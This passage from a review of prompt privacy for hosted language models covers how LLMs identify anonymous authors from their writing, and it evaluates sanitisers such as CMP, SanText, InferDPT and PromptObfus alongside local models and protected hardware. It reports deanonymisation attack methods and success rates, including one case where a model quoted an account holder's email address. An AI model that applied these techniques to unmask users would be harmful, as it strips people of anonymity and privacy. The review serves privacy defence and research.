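Lermen and colleagues used this kind of detail to search for people on a large scale. Their program uses a language model to list the identifying details in someone's posts, finds profiles with similar details, compares the closest matches and estimates how likely a match is to be correct. They tested it by matching LinkedIn profiles to accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum, after removing names and links from the accounts. Among about 89,000 candidates, it found 45% of the right accounts when set so that 99% of its answers were correct. An older method, adapted from one used to unmask Netflix reviewers, found 0.1%. The people in this test had openly linked their two accounts, so they may have been less careful than someone trying to stay anonymous.

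The closest case to a chatbot prompt is a set of interviews that Anthropic published, in which an AI asked 125 scientists how they used AI in their work. Anthropic had removed some identifying details. Lermen and colleagues gave a language model web search and asked it to identify 33 of the scientists, who had talked about their past research. It got 9 right and 2 wrong, and named nobody for the other 22. The team had to judge the matches by hand, so the number of correct matches is uncertain.

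These searches depend mainly on what people say, and small details add up. In one test, the program searched for Reddit users who had discussed films in two sets of communities. When set so that 90% of its answers were correct, it found 3% of those who had mentioned one film in both sets and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more. Details would add up in the same way over a long conversation with a chatbot.

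In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (late 2026) gave language models a single text, without web access or a list of candidates, and asked who wrote it. Claude Fable 5.2 named the author of 55% of 15,136 peer reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference. Nobody had published those reviews or their authors' names, so the model must have recognised the reviewers from their other writing. When the team added a list of 3,672 possible reviewers, accuracy on a sample rose to 76%.

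Fable 5.2 also identified the author's account for 31% of recent Reddit comments. The figure was 69% for people who had posted more than 500 times in the same community over the previous year, and 2% for those who hadn't posted there at all. On the recent public texts, when the model gave a confidence of at least 25%, it was right 87% of the time, so an attacker would know which answers to trust.

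Neither team reports a test on text from a word-level sanitiser. Strong noise would probably weaken both attacks, because it changes the names of films, employers and projects that help identify people. One of Desai and colleagues' experiments supports this. Given the full text of a small set of research papers, Claude Opus 5.5 named a co-author for 76% of them. When it was given only five keywords and asked to name two people who work on the topic, it named a co-author for 12%. A sanitiser that preserves only the broad subject may therefore reveal fairly little to this kind of attack. Much more detail would remain with weak noise, or with a sanitiser that tends to leave rare words unchanged.

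Paraphrasing only partly hid who wrote a text. Desai and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite texts to disguise the author's style while keeping the content. Opus 5.5 then identified the author of 10% of Reddit comments, down from 17%. Accuracy fell from about 41% to 15% on unpublished peer reviews, but only from 35% to 31% on research papers.

Most chatbot users have published far less than a machine-learning researcher. In The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, the journalist Kelsey Piper described how Claude Opus 4.7 recognised her from 125 words of an unpublished draft. It could not name friends of hers who publish little, although it sometimes guessed other people from the same social circle. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reported that another journalist, Tom Chivers, got a similar result with a passage from his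 own book. The blog post *Claude doesn't know who you are*, whose writer describes having a very small online presence, reported that the next version of the model refused more often and never named the writer. Refusals don't protect users from the provider, which controls how its model behaves.

A provider doesn't have to rely on public writing either. When Zhang and Zhang's program had to find possible authors of a news article by itself, its list of 20 included the right person only 1.2% of the time. With a prepared database of authors and samples of their work, this rose to 78%. A provider's stored conversations could serve as such a database for its own customers, including those who have never published anything. The provider could then match a logged-out user's prompt to an existing account.

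### When the user is logged in

When a prompt is sent from an account, the login identifies the customer whatever the text contains, and the model may also have access to the account details. In an early test by Desai and colleagues through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the model named the account holder as the author of a text they had written and quoted their email address. The researchers ran nearly all their later tests through a connection that didn't give the model account details.

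Disguising the writer can help against the provider only if the user also sends the prompt without logging in. Even if the user is logged in, it may work against contractors or lawyers who never see the account details.

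## Does a protected prompt still get a useful answer?

Hiding a prompt's content or its writer's identity is of little use if the hosted model can't answer the altered prompt. The user needs a privacy budget low enough to hide that information but high enough to keep the question answerable.

### Broken sentences

In the test by Mattern and colleagues, CMP changed the part of speech of 17.3% of words at ε = 8 and 7.8% at ε = 10. If the changes are independent, a 20-word question has a 2% chance of keeping every word's part of speech at ε = 8 and a 20% chance at ε = 10.

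CMP replaces each word independently, so errors build up. A hosted model can often interpret a prompt despite a grammatical error, but it cannot detect that "two tablets" was changed to "five tablets". The figures for parts of speech therefore understate the damage. These budgets also don't hide the writer from the adaptive attacker in the IMDb test.

Carpentier, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Preempting Text Sanitization Utility in Resource-Constrained Privacy-Preserving LLM Interactions*, give an example of sanitisation that damages a text and still leaves personal details exposed. They sanitised a short profile of an invented woman, Emily Carter, with a version of CMP that uses the 1,024-dimensional embedding of the language model BART. At ε = 100, the output lost its grammar and spacing, and "Emily" became "Rachel", but it kept the house number, street, town and eight of the nine digits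 of her social security number. Her surname also remained in her email address. At ε = 35, the output was a string of unrelated fragments, some in other alphabets.

Output can also be readable because the sanitiser changed almost nothing. When Carpentier and colleagues repeated experiments by Feyisetan and colleagues with an exact search for the nearest word, in most of them CMP returned the original word 99% of the time. They suspect that the published results came from a faster, approximate search. Such a high rate is plausible in 300 dimensions, where noise of length 30 typically moves a vector only about 1.7 units towards any particular neighbour (30 divided by the square root of 300). The neighbour becomes the nearest word only if that movement exceeds half the distance to it. Because CMP changed so few words, Carpentier and colleagues added a step that picks at random among the neighbours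 of the word it has chosen.

### What a label needs and what an answer needs

Many of the favourable results for word-level sanitisation come from classification tasks. Mao and Zhao (2026) observe in *LLMs as Linguistic Chameleons* that work on differential privacy for language models often focuses on tasks that need little detail, such as sentiment analysis.

As a rough calculation, suppose a sanitiser keeps each word 30% of the time, and a news report contains 12 words that each mark it as sport. At least one of the 12 survives 99% of the time, and some of the replacements will be sporting words too. But if a good answer depends on three exact words (a drug, a dose and an age), all three survive only 2.7% of the time.

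Changing a single verb can also alter the instruction, turning a request to shorten a letter into a request to translate it. Some designs avoid this by sending the instruction unaltered and sanitising only the attached document. That works for "Summarise this report", but not for "Can I take ibuprofen with my blood pressure tablets?", because the question itself contains the private information.

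*Anti-adversarial Learning* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested SanText on two tasks with GPT-4o mini as the hosted model. The model's accuracy at sorting news by topic fell from 87.5% to 61.5%, but its accuracy at answering questions about invented counselling patients fell only from 96.9% to 91.0%. Replacing words with arbitrary ones still gave 90.0% on the same questions, so most answers can't have depended on the words that changed. In the paper's example, SanText garbled the patient's age and city but kept the complaint about unstable emotions and the job as a driver.

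So the type of task is a poor guide to whether a protected prompt will get a useful answer. A user has to consider whether the answer depends on the words that the noise will change. *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions* (2026) similarly concludes that the value of a sensitive detail depends on what the user wants and on which other details the prompt contains.

### Repairing the answer at home

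The reply to a noisy prompt answers a slightly different question. *InferDPT* (Tong, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposed using a second, smaller language model on the user's own machine to turn that reply into an answer to the original question. The system is for open-ended writing, in which the hosted model continues a text.

The first step is a new sanitiser called RANTEXT. It splits the document into GPT-4's tokens and discards any token outside a vocabulary of 11,000 common English ones, which removes many proper nouns. For each remaining token it adds random noise to the embedding and measures the distance r between the noisy point and the original. Every token closer to the original than r goes on a list of candidates. RANTEXT then draws a replacement from the list, giving a candidate at distance d the weight

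e^(½ε × (1 − d/r)).

The original token is always on the list and has the largest weight, e^(½ε). Every other candidate has a weight of at least 1, so if the list holds 550 tokens, the original is kept at most 0.8% of the time at ε = 3 and at most 21% at ε = 10. CusText, with 20 candidates, keeps far more of the text.

In the second step, the hosted model continues the noisy document. At ε = 2, "Sam lives in downtown Boston" became "Lin living at city Barcelona", and GPT-4's continuation described a woman who loves cafes and beaches. In the third step, the local model receives the original document and GPT-4's continuation, and is instructed to extend the original using mainly material from the continuation. It can change "she" back to "he" and drop the beaches. The third step causes no privacy loss as long as its output stays on the device. If the user pastes the repaired text into the next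 prompt, that text needs sanitising too.

The formal guarantee is weaker than it looks because the proof doesn't compare what RANTEXT would send for two different original tokens. It compares two tokens while holding fixed the list and the token at its centre, but in use each original token produces a list centred on itself. Tong and colleagues write that the method carries no accumulated privacy risk because it randomises each token only once. But budgets add up across tokens, so even if the bound for each token held, a 50-token document at ε = 3 would have a total budget of 150.

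### How much the hosted model adds

To test the system, Tong and colleagues took the first 50 tokens of an article and generated the next 100. Their main measure, MAUVE, gives a collection of machine-written texts a higher score the more it resembles a collection of human-written ones. The local model was Vicuna, with 7 billion parameters compressed to 3.89 gigabytes, and the hosted model was GPT-4. For the medical texts, the local model was Llama 3.1 8B and the hosted model was Claude 3.5 Haiku.

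| Texts | Local model alone | InferDPT, stricter | InferDPT, looser | Hosted model, original text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 0.197 | 0.542 (ε = 1) | 0.587 (ε = 3) | 0.671 |
| Wikipedia | 0.158 | 0.245 (ε = 1) | 0.274 (ε = 3) | 0.453 |
| Research papers | 0.366 | 0.359 (ε = 1) | 0.395 (ε = 3) | 0.736 |
| Finance | 0.106 | 0.132 (ε = 2) | 0.184 (ε = 10) | 0.284 |
| Medical questions | 0.562 | 0.633 (ε = 2) | 0.664 (ε = 10) | 0.733 |

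Tong and colleagues' claim that the results are comparable to GPT-4's is fair only for the news articles. At ε = 3, InferDPT closed 82% of the gap between the local model and GPT-4 on news articles, 39% on Wikipedia text and 8% on research papers. At ε = 1, it did slightly worse on research papers than the local model alone.

A second measure, coherence, scores how similar the continuation is in meaning to the opening. On news, InferDPT scored 0.736 at ε = 3, above GPT-4's 0.632. But Vicuna alone scored 0.627, so the measure barely separates a small model from a large one. InferDPT probably scores well because its local model receives the original opening with an instruction to stay close to it.

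Even on news, the gain may be in style rather than content. At ε = 1 very few of the user's words reach GPT-4, so its continuation can contain little about the user's subject, yet the MAUVE score nearly triples. If the content of GPT-4's reply mattered much, a more accurate prompt should bring the final text closer to what GPT-4 would have written from the original, but raising ε from 1 to 3 increased that similarity only from 0.574 to 0.584. The choice of local model mattered more. At ε = 2, replacing Vicuna with Llama 2 lowered coherence from 0.735 to 0.411, whereas raising ε from 2 to 10 with Vicuna increased it only to 0.773. The paper did not test giving the local model a well-written GPT-4 text on an unrelated subject, which would have been a useful control.

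Neither measure shows whether an answer is right. Gu and colleagues tested this on medical exam questions, dialogue summaries and programming tasks. The table compares InferDPT with a simple program that masks recognisable patterns such as phone numbers. The scores are accuracy for the exam questions, overlap with a reference summary for the dialogues, and similarity to reference code for the programming tasks.

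| Hosted model | Questions, masking | Questions, InferDPT | Summaries, masking | Summaries, InferDPT | Code, masking | Code, InferDPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.171 | 0.241 | 0.104 | 0.042 | 0.510 | 0.263 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.332 | 0.154 | 0.202 | 0.045 | 0.489 | 0.292 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.333 | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.018 | 0.619 | 0.251 |

InferDPT did worse in eight of the nine comparisons, often by more than half. Attackers did infer sensitive attributes less often with InferDPT than with masking, but they recovered exact sensitive values roughly 8% to 9% of the time with either method. Mao and Zhao also found that InferDPT lost accuracy on question answering.

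Gu and colleagues' test puts InferDPT at a disadvantage in some ways. InferDPT's standard instruction asks the local model to continue a text, which suits neither an exam question nor a summary. The "hosted" models were also about as small as the local models that InferDPT uses, so they could add little. The results table has no scores for unprotected prompts, which makes the low accuracy of every method on the exam questions hard to interpret. The summaries and code are still strong evidence that a paragraph can read well after this treatment but fail at the task.

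### Checking a prompt before sending it

Carpentier and colleagues accept that many sanitised prompts will be useless and try to catch them before the user pays for an answer. In their example, a company sanitises documents before a hosted model summarises them for an employee. A small model on the company's own machines first summarises both the original and the sanitised document. A second program then predicts how good the hosted model's summary will be from ε, the similarity between the two documents, and the similarity of each local summary to the original document. If the prediction is poor, the company can try a larger ε or keep the local summary of the original.

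The team tried this on 1,500 news articles, with Llama 3 8B and Gemini 2.0 Flash as the hosted models. They scored each summary by how similar its meaning was to the original article, where 1 is a perfect match. On unaltered articles, Llama 3 averaged 0.86 and Gemini 0.83, while three small models with at most about a billion parameters averaged 0.78 to 0.80.

When noise was added in Llama 3's 4,096-dimensional embedding, every privacy budget up to ε = 250 changed about 99.9% of the tokens, and the summaries had almost no relation to the article. At ε = 500, a fifth of the articles scored below 0.25 and another fifth above 0.62, so a user who knew ε could predict little about the result for any one prompt. Llama 3's average score reached 0.7 at about ε = 650 and 0.82 at ε = 1,000.

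In the least favourable setting, predictions from ε alone were too optimistic by more than 0.1 for 19% of prompts. The local check cut that share to 7%, which gives the paper's headline saving of up to 12% of prompts. The average saving over four combinations of embedding and hosted model was 7.75 percentage points. However, the 7% was measured with the small model also correcting the grammar of the sanitised text before either model summarised it. Without that correction, the same small model cut the share only to 15%.

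The check can also weaken the privacy guarantee, because it uses the original document to decide what to send. In the earlier example, SanText replaces "ibuprofen" with one of four words. Suppose the program rejects any output more than one unit from the original. It would then send "aspirin" for "ibuprofen" but never for "insulin", which is three units away. A provider that received "aspirin" could rule out "insulin", whatever the value of ε. A check based on predicted quality is less blunt, but it also favours outputs that resemble the original.

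A small local model that reads the unaltered article scores about 0.80. The hosted model doesn't match that on sanitised text until ε is somewhere between 650 and 1,000. At any stricter setting (a lower ε), the company would on average get a better summary, by this measure, by using the local model and sending nothing to the host.

### Choosing replacements that keep the answer

Li and colleagues' own method, PromptObfus, has no formal guarantee and chooses replacement words by their effect on the task. A detector marks names, places and organisations, and the program also marks a set share of the rarest words, from 10% to 30% in the tests. A language model, RoBERTa, proposes ten words that fit each gap. The program discards any that are too close in meaning to the original and tries the rest on a small stand-in for the hosted model. For each word, it measures the gradient, which indicates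 how strongly the stand-in's output would react to the change, and it keeps the word with the smallest gradient.

The table compares PromptObfus with the redaction tool Presidio. The last column shows how often an attacker inferred the patient's occupation from the counselling prompts.

| Method | News topics correct | Questions correct | Occupation inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 87.5% | 96.9% | 60.3% |
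| Presidio | 83.3% | 96.9% | 55.0% |
| PromptObfus, 10% of rare words | 85.3% | 96.0% | 45.8% |
| PromptObfus, 30% of rare words | 83.8% | 90.5% | 17.3% |

For users who want to hide a job or a home town while asking about something else, this program offered a better trade-off between privacy and usefulness than SanText did in the same tests. However, it changed the "39-year-old driver in Toronto" to a "commercial assistant in LA". That does no harm to a question about moods but would spoil one about night shifts or Canadian health care. The program also doesn't restore the real details in the reply. Because it has no ε, it guarantees no limit on what an attacker could learn by running it on guessed originals and comparing the results. The tests didn't include this attack.

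Mao and Zhao go further and move the whole prompt to another subject. Their system, CROSS-MAP, might turn "the thief robs the bank" into "the waiter wipes the table". It keeps the dictionary on the user's device and translates the reply back. It answered 93% of questions about a supplied passage correctly, and across four collections of such questions, only 3.1% of the sensitive phrases stayed in the text. The hosted model can still work out who did what to whom in a disguised passage, but it can't answer whether metformin and wine mix if the disguise has changed the subject of the question. Mao and Zhao acknowledge that tasks which depend heavily on meaning remain harder.

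### What people use instead

Differential privacy is popular in research on prompt privacy, accounting for 12 of the 31 papers that Ganesh and colleagues reviewed. None of the 11 public tools in their survey used it. Five (Jan, llama.cpp, LocalAI, Ollama and Shimmy) run a model on the user's own machine, four alter or mask the prompt, and two (Tinfoil and Phala) rely on protected hardware. The team found the tools through a public list and web searches and didn't count users, so the survey doesn't show how popular the tools are. They attribute the absence of differential privacy to accessibility, since a user can easily see what a redaction tool has removed.

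The protected hardware is a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that keeps data sealed off from whoever operates the machine. The model reads the real prompt inside it, and the chip can send the user's software, on request, a signed statement of which program is running. Running a model this way is much faster than computing on encrypted text. Tong and colleagues cite one encrypted system that needed 24 minutes and 93 gigabytes of traffic for a single token.

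| Option | Whom the user must trust | What stays exposed | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level sanitisation | The sanitiser and whoever chose its settings | Prompt length, often the topic and style, and any words it leaves alone | Severe when details matter |
| Redaction of names | The detector | Everything it doesn't flag, including clues from context | Small, unless the answer needs the hidden detail |
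| Local model | The user's device and the software on it | Nothing to a provider, but the text remains on the device | As good as the local model |
| Protected hardware | The chip maker and the service's software | Account details, and the time and size of messages | None, but only for models offered this way |

Redaction reduces an answer's usefulness least when the answer doesn't depend on the hidden details, as with Presidio on the counselling questions. It does little to protect someone who describes a private illness in ordinary words. Protected hardware and local models can protect that person because they work without identifying which words are private.

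Ganesh and colleagues use imaginary users to work through the choice of privacy method. Tao, who isn't a native English speaker, wants help with casual emails, and redaction would be good enough. Sasha summarises confidential reports at work and needs both accuracy and strong protection. Neither would accept the loss of quality under differential privacy.

A local model is the most direct alternative to word-level sanitisation, because InferDPT and the utility check both need one anyway. A user who has installed one can give it the original prompt and send the hosted model only questions that contain nothing private. Ganesh and colleagues recommend choosing between the two models according to how sensitive the matter is. The user then has to judge how sensitive each prompt is, which the designers of word-level methods wanted to spare them.
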